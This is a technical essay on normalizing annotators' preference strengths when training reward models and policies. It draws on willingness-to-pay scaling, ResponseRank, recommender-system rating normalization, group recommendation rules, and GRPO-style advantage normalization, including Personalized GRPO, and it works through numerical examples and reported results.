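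amountᵢ = (cᵢ / μᵢ) · g

A rich annotator has a low μᵢ and so states larger amounts. Here are three invented annotators who would all like a medical error and a spelling mistake fixed:

| | Stakes (c) | Value of a dollar (μ) | Medical fix | Spelling fix | After dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | $10 | $1 | 2.22 and 0.22 |
| Rich | 1 | 0.2 | $50 | $5 | 2.22 and 0.22 |
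| High stakes | 5 | 1 | $50 | $5 | 2.22 and 0.22 |

With raw dollar amounts, the rich annotator gets as much weight as the one with five times as much at stake, and no analysis of the amounts could distinguish the two. Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation removes the extra weight that comes from being rich, but also the extra weight that comes from higher stakes. It preserves the fact that each person values the medical fix ten times as much as the spelling fix, which rankings would lose.

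The paper defends the division with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's rewards by one positive number leaves their preferences between models unchanged. That is true for one person, but when five people train one reward and each gets a different multiplier, the multipliers determine whose amounts count for more. Whitfill and Slocum would probably reply that they are trying to learn a single preference, the developer's, and that annotators only help to report it. On that reading, the division corrects for differences in how annotators use the scale and is easier to defend, but it can't also be evidence that money measures how much different people have at stake.

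The division is harder to check because no two annotators judged the same training pair. One person's standard deviation may be larger because their pairs differed more. The final dataset also mixes dollar amounts with amounts on a scale where a reference improvement was worth 1. If one annotator used both units, dividing by a single standard deviation would not reconcile them. Several annotators did judge a small separate set, and they agreed about 67% of the time.

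The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments didn't differ greatly, though that research concerned other goods. Dee, the annotator with narrow scores, would have to give something up to show how strong her preferences are, but she gives up nothing by naming a hypothetical price, even an exaggerated one.

### Ranking strengths within one annotator

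If strengths aren't comparable between people, developers can avoid comparing them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model learns to reproduce that ranking and which response the annotator chose in each comparison.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The items in the ranking are whole comparisons, and each one's score is its reward gap. A dummy item with a score of zero sits at the bottom, so every chosen response has to beat the rejected one. For a strong preference with gap Δ₁ and a weak one with gap Δ₂,

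P(ranking) = e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) · e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)

When both gaps are zero, the formula pushes the strong preference's gap up by 0.67 and the weak one's by 0.17. The plain Bradley-Terry loss would push each up by 0.5. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Multiplying all of a person's stated strengths by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, so wealth and a taste for strong words no longer matter. The ranking also ignores stakes, so an annotator for whom every answer is important gets the same kind of ranking as one who hardly cares. Someone who marks everything "much better" supplies no ranking of strengths, and their labels count as ordinary choices.

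Simulations show why response times have to be compared within one annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times for groups of comparisons, giving each group its own random speed as if it came from a different annotator. A method that converted times directly into reward gaps did worse than one that ignored them. Ranking times within each group matched the accuracy of plain Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data.

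They then tried four kinds of ranking on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators and four judgments per pair. RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, measured how well each reward model generalized:

| Source of the ranking | Ranked within one annotator? | Result on RewardBench 2, against plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | No | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | Yes | 0.6 points higher, within chance (p = 0.414) |
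| Response time | Yes, and among responses of similar length | Poor |
| Random order | No | No benefit |

Response times may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to explain and categorize their choices, which added time unrelated to how strongly they preferred a response. Stated strength had only two levels, and a ranking needs comparisons at different levels, so many labels couldn't be used. The gain from stated strength was small, but a finer scale might increase it.

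Agreement was the best signal, and training with it matched plain Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers a response. Four people who all slightly prefer A agree completely, while a pair on which one person has a great deal at stake can split them three to one. Training on agreement makes the reward gap widest where annotators agree most, which can help estimate a shared quality but disadvantages the minority with strong preferences.

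### Whether stated strength is reliable

Khorasani and colleagues checked whether strong judgments predict what another annotator will say. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 with at least three judgments, held one judgment out, and kept the pair if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then compared the held-out choice with the average strength of the others, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

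| Average strength of the others | Held-out judgments | Agreed on the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the weakest and strongest groups is 3.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3. Khorasani and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the levels are equally spaced or that they work as probabilities. It also doesn't show whether the difference comes from a larger gap in reward or from less noise. The rates are high partly because the test left out pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed.

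Even so, 3,929 judgments without a single dissent are suspicious. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped tasks whose three closest judgments lay more than two points apart. If HelpSteer3 went through a similar filter, that alone would produce the perfect scores, and the audit would reflect the filter more than the strength of the preferences. When two annotators favor A by an average of 2 or more, any vote for B is at least three points from one of them, so the filter would have removed the pair. A dissent could survive only if the other two annotators had both chosen "slightly better".

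The other check asked the same people twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same response preferred after three days |
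|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Ignoring that option, people who pick the response they really prefer 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice 68% of the time. The same calculation puts the rate of picking the preferred response at 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". In a Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 1, those rates imply reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, a ratio of about two to one. Wang and colleagues' multipliers for the top and bottom of their three-step scale have a ratio of three to one.

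Ten people are too few to establish this ratio. The 15-point gap between the two rows has a standard error of about 11, so it could be chance. The researchers still kept only the "much better" judgments for testing their models. This makes sense if they wanted a clean test, but it also removes anyone who rarely uses strong words.

Both checks test whether another person, or the same person later, would make the same choice. Stated strength probably predicts this, although the evidence is thinner than the 100% figures suggest. The three-prompt experiment also shows that the amounts one person gives can indicate which improvements matter more to that person. None of these studies tested whether two people who say "much better", or who name the same price, have the same amount at stake. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work give annotators a fixed budget to spread over all their prompts.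 This would force people to choose between improvements, but if everyone got the same budget, each person's total would be the same regardless of how much they had at stake.

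## What recommender systems show

Recommender systems have handled generous, strict and erratic raters since the 1990s, using far more data than preference datasets contain. Netflix released over 100 million film ratings from more than 480,000 customers for a prediction contest that began in 2006. The usual technique, *collaborative filtering*, uses other people's ratings to predict what one person will think of an item.

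### Borrowing other people's deviations

GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended Usenet news articles, predicted user a's rating of item y with this formula:

prediction = mₐ + Σᵤ wₐᵤ · (sᵤ(y) − mᵤ) / Σᵤ wₐᵤ

Each neighbor u contributes the difference between their rating of the item and their mean rating mᵤ. The weight wₐᵤ is the correlation between the past ratings of users a and u, so people with similar taste get more weight. The formula then adds user a's mean, mₐ.

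*An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2002) uses a small table of film ratings as an illustration. Nathan gave three films 5, 1 and 5. Joe gave the same films 5, 2 and 5, and Al gave them 2, 2 and 4. Joe's ratings have a correlation of 1 with Nathan's, and Al's have a correlation of 0.5. Joe gave *Titanic* a 4 and Al gave it a 2, so the weighted average of their raw ratings is 3.33. But Joe's 4 equals his mean rating, and Al's 2 is half a star below his. Centring takes the weighted average of these differences instead, which puts Nathan's predicted rating at 3.5, just below his own mean of 3.67.

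The researchers tested this step on 100,000 ratings from 943 users of the film website MovieLens. They hid ten ratings from each test user and predicted them with 404 versions of the algorithm. Centring clearly reduced the average error. Z-scoring, which also multiplies the result by user a's standard deviation, did slightly better than centring, but the researchers concluded that the difference wasn't significant.

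Herlocker and colleagues had also expected rankings to be better than ratings for finding similar users, but found no improvement. With 20 neighbors, the average error was 0.756 stars using ranks and 0.755 using ratings. They blame ties, which are common on a five-star scale.

In *Scale And Translation Invariant Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Lemire (2004) modified many algorithms so that a user's offset and spread no longer mattered. This generally made the algorithms more accurate. On ratings of films and jokes, the simplest of the modified algorithms beat comparably simple methods by at least 3%.

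Larger gains can come from a weak baseline. *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports that normalization cut the error of matrix factorization on MovieLens from 1.497 stars to 0.828. Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. An error of 1.497 is very poor, since Herlocker and colleagues got 0.835 on MovieLens data just by predicting each film's average rating for everyone. With a stronger variant of matrix factorization, normalization reduced the error only from 0.797 to 0.783.

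### User offsets in the Netflix data

A user's mean can be high because they are generous or because they choose good films. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, separate the two by fitting an offset for each film as well as each user:

predicted rating = overall mean + aᵤ + f(y)

In one example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people do, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. Joe's offset is therefore −0.3. Someone who watches only films like *Titanic* and rates them as others do has a high mean rating but an offset of zero.

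The simplest version of the method estimates aᵤ by adding up the user's deviations from what the film offsets predict, then dividing by the number of ratings plus 10. The extra 10 shrinks the estimate toward zero, by half for a user with 10 ratings but by only 5% for a user with 208, the Netflix average. In the Netflix data, the fitted user offsets had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars, nearly as large as the 0.48 for film offsets.

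The offsets also changed over time. Koren and Bell added these changes one at a time and measured the root-mean-square error on later ratings:

| Model | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Fixed offsets for users and films | 0.9799 |
| Film offsets change over time | 0.9771 |
| User offsets also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| Each user also gets an offset for each day | 0.9605 |
| Each user also gets a scale factor, which varies by day | 0.9555 |

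None of these models accounts for a user's taste in films, yet the last one came close to Netflix's own recommender, which scored 0.9514. The daily offsets brought the largest improvement. Koren and Bell found that the ratings a user gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of mood, because each rating influences the next, or because someone else in the household is using the account. Daily offsets can't directly improve predictions for a day with no earlier ratings, but they still help by keeping one unusual day from distorting the estimate of the user's lasting habits and tastes.

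This suggests that one offset per annotator may be too coarse. But centring each day's ratings on their own mean would bring back the problem that Knowles and Lo found with normalizing single batches. Koren and Bell can avoid it because thousands of other people rated the same films.

The coarseness of a scale also affects how reliably people repeat a rating. Herlocker and colleagues point out that someone who gives *Star Wars* 83 out of 100 is unlikely to choose exactly 83 a month later, but may well repeat a rating on a five-point scale. This favors coarse scales, though they appear more reliable partly because they hide small changes. They also produce ties, which make rankings less useful.

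### Comparing normalization methods

Z-scoring keeps the shape of a user's rating distribution, so it can't correct for someone who gives mostly 5s and an occasional 1. *Flatter Is Better* (Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher, 2021) compares it with methods that can. One of them, *decoupling*, replaces each rating with the share of the user's ratings that are lower, plus half the share that are equal. Jin and Si tested decoupling in 2004 on the EachMovie film ratings and found it more effective than Gaussian normalization, which is closely related to z-scoring.

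Mansoury and colleagues propose using percentiles instead. They give the example of Alice, who uses the whole scale, and Bob, who never goes below 3. In one version of their method, a 4 from Alice is at her 80th percentile and a 4 from Bob is at his 50th. They then fed each kind of input to the same matrix factorization model and scored its ten recommendations per user from 0 to 1, with more credit for good items near the top:

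| Dataset | Raw | Z-score | Gaussian | Decoupling | Percentile (middle of ties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| CiaoDVD (films) | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| FilmTrust (films) | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.138 | 0.314 |
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.156 |

Decoupling beat Gaussian normalization on all four datasets, as Jin and Si would have predicted, but it beat raw ratings only on FilmTrust. Z-scoring did not consistently help. One reason may be that this model already fits an offset for each user. Another is that more than half of CiaoDVD's users gave every item the same rating, so their z-scores are undefined.

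The percentile results are hard to interpret. By the definitions above, when a user has many ratings, a percentile taken at the middle of any ties is almost exactly 100 times the decoupling score. MovieLens 1M has about 166 ratings per user, so percentiles and decoupling scores should contain nearly the same information, yet percentiles scored twice as high. The gap probably comes from how the experiment implemented or scaled the inputs, which may also explain some of the percentiles' advantage over raw ratings.

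Implementation can matter this much elsewhere too. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii and P, 2024) found that some open-source versions of the standard method Bayesian Personalized Ranking departed from the original paper and performed up to 50% worse. With careful tuning, the same method beat a newer neural one by 10% on the Million Song Dataset.

In a reward model, averaging the percentiles of people who rated the same responses would amount to a Borda count.

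### Thresholds and ranking losses

Another approach is to learn what each user means by each star. Koren and Sill, in *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, treat ratings as ordered categories and allow users to have different internal scales. Their method, OrdRec, can be written as

P(user u gives y at least k stars) = σ(qᵤ(y) − ζᵤₖ)

where qᵤ(y) is how much the user likes the item and ζᵤₖ is that user's threshold for k stars. Suppose two users like a film equally, with q = 2. If one has a five-star threshold of 1.5 and the other has one of 3, they give it five stars with probabilities of 62% and 27%. Koren and Sill demonstrated the method on Netflix and Yahoo! Music ratings. As with annotators, a low threshold could reflect generosity or strong feelings. That ambiguity does little harm in a recommender, because both explanations predict the same ratings from that person.

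Differences in strictness can even be useful. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that all users agree on the order of the items but that each gives a thumbs-up only to items above a personal threshold. If all thresholds were the same, the ratings could only split the items into two groups. When thresholds vary, strict users' ratings separate the best items from the rest, and lenient users' ratings separate the worst.

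But the platform doesn't know anyone's threshold in advance. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the number of users needed for a nearly perfect ranking of n items grows with n², whereas the number of pairwise comparisons needed grows only with n log n. In the simplest case, with m users, the total uncertainty across all items is about 2n²/m places. For 100 items, that is about 20 places with 1,000 users and 2 places with 10,000. This supports using comparisons rather than ratings for estimating a shared quality, although Villemaud and colleagues assume that nobody makes mistakes.

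Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) avoids rating scales altogether. It pairs an item i that a user chose with an item j that they didn't, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(xᵤ(i) − xᵤ(j))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a separate score xᵤ for each user. A user's offset cancels, as it does in a comparison between two responses, but it can still affect training through the choice of pairs. Mnih, in *Taxonomy-informed latent factor models for implicit feedback*, trained a model to rank users' highly rated music above music they hadn't rated. If "highly rated" means above a fixed score, generous users supply more of the pairs.

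Heavy users supply more pairs too. In a catalog of 1,000 items, someone who chose 10 generates 9,900 pairs, and someone who chose 200 generates 160,000. Drawing a user at random before drawing a pair would give every user the same total weight. The Netflix contest instead addressed the imbalance in its test data, where light users supplied a larger share of the ratings than in the training data. Koren and Bell explain that a recommender should serve all users equally, however much they rate.

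A heavy user of a recommender has less influence over any single item than a prolific annotator might have in a reward model. A Netflix customer rates each film only once, and the average film has 5,600 ratings. In preference data, one annotator may be the only person who judged a prompt, and may have judged hundreds of similar prompts.

### Converting the prediction back

A recommender that learns from normalized ratings has to convert its predictions back to each user's scale. *recommenderlab* (2022), which describes a software package for building recommenders, says that normalization should ideally be reversible for this reason. In *User Bias Removal in Review Score Prediction* (2016), a model learns from z-scored reviews, and each prediction is then multiplied by the user's standard deviation and added to the user's mean. A predicted z-score of 0.5 becomes 4.25 stars for a user with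 a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but 3.1 stars for a user with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

A shared reward model omits this last step. It gives the response a single reward, and the policy learns from that reward regardless of who will read the response.

In a recommender, z-scoring also shifts influence toward neighbors whose ratings span a narrow range. But developers can check each prediction against the rating the recipient gives, and they can choose neighbors similar to each recipient. No held-out rating can show whether a reward shared by Ana and Ben should favor one or the other. Better accuracy from normalization in recommenders is therefore good evidence that people use scales differently, but weak evidence that normalizing a shared reward is fair.

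Herlocker and colleagues report one result that comes closer to a shared reward. They predicted ratings from all users with equal weight, ignoring similarity:

| Prediction | Average error in stars |
|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.8354 |
| Average deviation from each user's mean, plus the recipient's mean | 0.7835 |
| The same with z-scores | 0.7900 |

Centring helped a great deal, and z-scoring helped slightly less. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of centring other people's ratings from that of adding the recipient's mean. Only the first could carry over to a reward model. Adding the recipient's mean reduces the error without changing which film ranks first.

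### Choosing one item for a group

Recommending a restaurant to a group of friends is closer to training a shared reward, because everyone gets the same result. *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (2015) defines two popular rules for combining members' ratings. One adds them up, which is equivalent to averaging when everyone rates everything. The other, *least misery*, scores each item by the lowest rating any member gives it.

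Here are the winners under these rules and the Borda count, using Ana, Ben and Chi's scores for P, Q and R:

| Rule | Raw scores | Centred | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | P | P | R |
| Least misery | P | R | R |
| Borda count | Q | Q | Q |

Centring changes the winner under least misery, though not under the average. With raw scores, P's lowest score is 55, R's is 50 and Q's is 5. P wins, even though Ben and Chi both rank it last, because their lowest scores are still fairly high. If Chi had scored everything 20 points lower, R would have won, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Least misery on raw scores therefore gives strict scorers extra influence, which centring removes.

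Z-scoring creates a different problem. It turns Ben's 60 for P into −1.39 and Ana's 5 for Q into −1.22, so Ben's mild dislike counts as the greater misery. If low scores mean that a response would harm someone, z-scoring treats the lesser harm as the more serious one.

Z-scoring also amounts to a weighted average. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) notes that additive rules typically count all members equally and that weighted averages can reflect some members' greater importance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each of Ben's points count 8.5 times as much as each of Ana's because his ratings have a narrow spread, not because anyone judged him more important.

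*Finding Desirable Objects under Group Categorical Preferences* (2015) compared nine common rules and a new one against a ground truth. Of the common rules, Borda, Copeland and a variant of averaging did best, while least misery and "most pleasure", which uses the highest individual rating, did worst. But even Borda and Copeland had a precision of only about 0.1 at finding popular restaurants. Popularity is also a poor test of least misery, which is meant to protect the least satisfied member of a particular group.

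In a user study for *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), 284 participants gave 1,136 assessments of group recommendations, rating fairness, satisfaction and consensus from −3 to 3. Three of the rules for combining members' preferences (approval voting, majority voting and most pleasure) scored lower than the alternatives on all three measures. No rule was significantly fairer overall, but a rule's effect on perceived fairness depended on how opinion was divided within the group. The researchers also had a language model choose the rule for each group. When a minority disagreed with the rest, the model's choices led to significantly higher satisfaction than majority voting or most pleasure.

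*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) also adapts the rule to the group, switching between least misery and averaging. In mixed groups, it prioritizes less adaptable members, then tries to satisfy the others. This protects people with firm needs, but it would give annotators a reason to seem inflexible.

Adapting a reward model in this way would be harder, because one model covers many prompts, and annotators may be nearly unanimous on some and split into camps on others. Friends can also take turns getting what they want. In the scenarios for *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a group with a dissenting minority has already received three restaurant recommendations and is about to get a fourth, so the system could make up for an earlier disappointment. But an annotator who prefers short answers, in a pool that prefers long ones, would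 be overruled on every prompt.

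## Normalization during policy training

Developers often rescale the reward model's rewards again while training the policy. This can undo or compound an earlier choice about how to normalize annotators' ratings.

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response gets an *advantage*:

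advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative ones less likely. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do rewards of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The scale of the reward model's outputs therefore doesn't affect the advantages, and doubling every reward no longer has the same effect as halving λ.

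GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards can correct one distortion from earlier in the process. Prompts judged by hurried annotators have narrower reward gaps than prompts judged by careful ones, and the division gives both the same spread. But it also removes real differences in how much better one response is than another, so a choice between safe and dangerous advice gets advantages no larger than a choice between two similar poems.

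GRPO's normalization also amplifies noise when the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, much as z-scoring does for a nearly indifferent annotator. *RAGEN-2* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update, and this bound rises as the variance of the rewards falls. Other things being equal, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound 100-fold.

Normalization can cancel even a weight that developers chose deliberately. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) adds a small extra reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, to a main reward for agreeing with the majority answer. When every response in a group agrees, only the extra reward varies, so the coefficient cancels and the extra reward produces full-size advantages. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), changing such a coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference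 to the size of the advantages, and training collapsed every time. If a developer gave one panel of annotators a tenth of the usual weight, that panel's ratings alone could still determine the advantages whenever the other rewards tie.

When a group has only two responses, GRPO keeps only the order of their rewards, because the advantages are always +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in very large groups, GRPO maximizes the expected reward divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward part of the objective the same as in standard RLHF.

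*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the order of the rewards within a group, whatever the group's size. The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. On a summarization task, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had already reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. A judge model then preferred its summaries to those of the final GRPO policy 52% of the time. Some of the speed may come from larger updates, since with eight responses per group GOPO's advantages are typically about 31% larger than GRPO's.

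### Summing before or after normalizing

Suppose developers fit a separate reward to each annotator and want one policy to satisfy both Ana and Ben. The policy writes four responses to a prompt:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Ben's reward | 63 | 61 | 69 | 67 | 3.2 |
| Advantage, summing first | 1.30 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −1.30 | |
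| Ana's reward, normalized | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | 1 |
| Ben's reward, normalized | −0.63 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Advantage, normalizing first | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.63 | −0.63 | |

If developers add the two rewards and then normalize the sum, the advantages follow Ana's order exactly, and training discourages Ben's favorite, response 3. If they normalize each reward before adding, Ana's and Ben's rewards have the same spread, and training encourages both favorites equally.

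Z-scoring still lets a nurse have wide gaps between scores on medical answers and narrow ones on poems. Normalizing within each group of responses is stricter and removes that difference too, but equalizing people's influence separately in every situation can lead to cyclic choices. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a milder option, which measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on responses from the starting policy, and uses those values throughout training. Ana could then still outweigh Ben on prompts where her reward varies unusually widely.

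Most of the evidence on whether to normalize rewards before or after summing them comes from rewards that programs compute. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward within the group, add the results, and then normalize the sum across the whole batch of prompts. They apply any weights after the first normalization, so a weight of 0.1 still matters when the other rewards tie. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, their method gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% when they summed first. Summing first without dividing by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy but no correctly formatted answers.

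The gain is less consistent elsewhere. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on coding tasks. Average pass rates differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, but normalizing first was ahead by 1.6 points for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method did better than both. It changes only the number that the summed reward is divided by, so Ana's ranking would still prevail in the example.

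*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that none of four variants of separate normalization beat a single reward that put correctness first. This is weak evidence against separate normalization, because one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

Rewards with equal spreads don't necessarily affect the policy equally. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems in short answers, it learned to keep answers short well before it improved at math. Cutting the weight on length to half the weight on correctness barely changed how often answers ran too long. If annotators' rewards behave the same way, the annotator whose wishes are easiest to satisfy may get most of what they want even with half the weight.

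*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reducing a reward's weight as its average approaches the top of its range. On math problems, this gave higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Applied to per-annotator rewards, the method would shift weight towards the annotators the policy serves worst. But it would also bring back the problem of offsets, because it would treat a strict scorer's low average as dissatisfaction.

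### Personalized GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, argue that ordinary GRPO favors the majority's preferences and suppresses those of minorities. Their method divides users into clusters and keeps a running mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of all the rewards each cluster has received so far. A response for a user in cluster c then gets

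personalized advantage = (reward − μ_c) / σ_c

If μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the current group of responses, this equals

(σ_G / σ_c) · (GRPO advantage) + (μ_G − μ_c) / σ_c

The first term rescales the ordinary advantage, and the second shifts every response in the group by the same amount. Suppose a cluster has a mean reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and four new responses receive rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The personalized version multiplies these by 0.35 and adds 0.5, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The worst response no longer has a negative advantage because its reward equals the cluster's mean.

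### Whether ordinary GRPO suppresses minorities

The claim would be right if a single GRPO group contained responses for different users. Suppose two responses for majority users receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and two for minority users receive 0.4 and 0.2. The group mean is 0.55, so GRPO would discourage both minority responses, including the better one. Subtracting each cluster's mean would fix this, just as centring helps when different annotators rate different responses.

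But in Wang, Peters and colleagues' procedure, every response in a group is for the same user and prompt. If a cluster's rewards are usually low, the group mean is usually low too, so GRPO already removes the difference between clusters when it subtracts that mean.

The shift then has little effect on the average direction of training. Adding the same number to every advantage pushes up the probability of every sampled response, but the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so these pushes cancel out over many samples. The cancellation isn't perfect, because the group mean includes each response's own reward, but what remains points in the same direction as the ordinary update. *SocialRL* (2026) proves a related result: for a fixed prompt, GRPO's update approaches a positive multiple of the standard one as the group grows, and adjusting the learning rate can offset the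 difference in scale.

The change of scale could matter because a single learning rate can't compensate for a factor that differs between clusters. Wang, Peters and colleagues illustrate this with clusters in which 10%, 50% and 90% of responses pass a test. They calculate that GRPO's advantages have an average size of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, and conclude that GRPO suppresses the 10% and 90% clusters. But their formula gives the same advantages as GRPO. In the 10% cluster, for example, a pass gets +3 and a failure gets −0.33 under both methods.

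Their calculation assumes large groups, and a real difference appears in small ones. When all four responses pass or all four fail, GRPO's advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The last two columns below show how strongly each method favors passing responses on average, assuming that every prompt in a cluster has the same pass rate:

| Pass rate | Groups of four with identical rewards | GRPO | Personalized GRPO |
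|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

GRPO learns less from clusters with extreme pass rates, and Personalized GRPO reduces this disadvantage. But the disadvantage is as large for a majority that is easy to please as for a minority that is hard to please. Neither method gives a cluster more weight for being rare, so a cluster that supplies 10% of the prompts still has roughly 10% of the influence.

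### What the MovieLens experiments found

The main test used MovieLens. Given a user's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, the policy had to pick the film the user watched next. With Qwen3-8B and four options, Personalized GRPO was right 65.77% of the time and ordinary GRPO 63.79%. Personalized GRPO stayed ahead as the number of options rose.

A further comparison with the same model and dataset reports higher accuracy for both methods, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also gives the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters:

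| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.90% | 12.5 points |
| Normalizing by cluster within each batch | 73.66% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden preference for each user | 75.31% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.66% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.66% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.09% | 26.9 points |
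| Personalized GRPO, one cluster for everyone | 72.99% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters assigned at random | 72.03% | 18.4 points |

Putting everyone in one cluster improved accuracy by 1.1 points over GRPO, and using ten real clusters added another 2.7. But one cluster had a smaller gap than ten, so these results aren't evidence that the clusters made the policy fairer. The gap is also noisy. Random clusters should all have about the same mean and standard deviation, so the last two rows describe nearly the same method, yet their gaps differ by 8 points.

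The change of scale seems unlikely to explain the other 2.7 points. Clusters with accuracies of 66% and 78%, for instance, would have standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.41, so dividing by one instead of the other changes little. Chance could also explain them. The gain over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but that test covers variation between test questions, not between training runs. But accuracy fell steadily as the researchers randomized more of the cluster labels, and it stayed between 75.2% and 76.1% for each number of clusters they tried from 5 to 25. These results are more regular than chance alone would usually produce. Training with GRPO's group mean but the cluster's standard deviation would show how much the scale contributes.

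None of these experiments used annotators' judgments of responses. The MovieLens experiment clustered users by age, gender and occupation, and based the reward on the film the user watched, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. In another experiment, the policy wrote book reviews, and the reward measured how closely the text resembled a real review. The clusters were star ratings, so one person's five-star and one-star reviews would belong to different "preference groups".

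Two judge models preferred the personalized method's book reviews in 67–75% of comparisons. When the task was to describe the next song a user would play, they preferred its output in only 50–56%. These comparisons evaluate trained policies, which most studies of annotator normalization don't do, but they don't show what would happen with annotators who score differently.

### Conditioned and shared policies

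Normalization has different consequences for *conditioned* and *shared* policies. A conditioned policy, the kind Personalized GRPO trains, receives information about the user and can answer different people differently. A shared policy gives everyone the same distribution of answers.

Suppose Ana prefers a short answer by 2 points of reward and Ben prefers a long one by 0.5. The starting model writes each kind half the time, and λ is 1. Under the penalized objective, the best policies give each person their preferred length this often:

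| | Ana gets a short answer | Ben gets a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, raw rewards | 88% | 62% |
| Conditioned, normalized rewards | 88% | 88% |
| Shared, raw rewards | 68% | 32% |
| Shared, normalized rewards | 50% | 50% |

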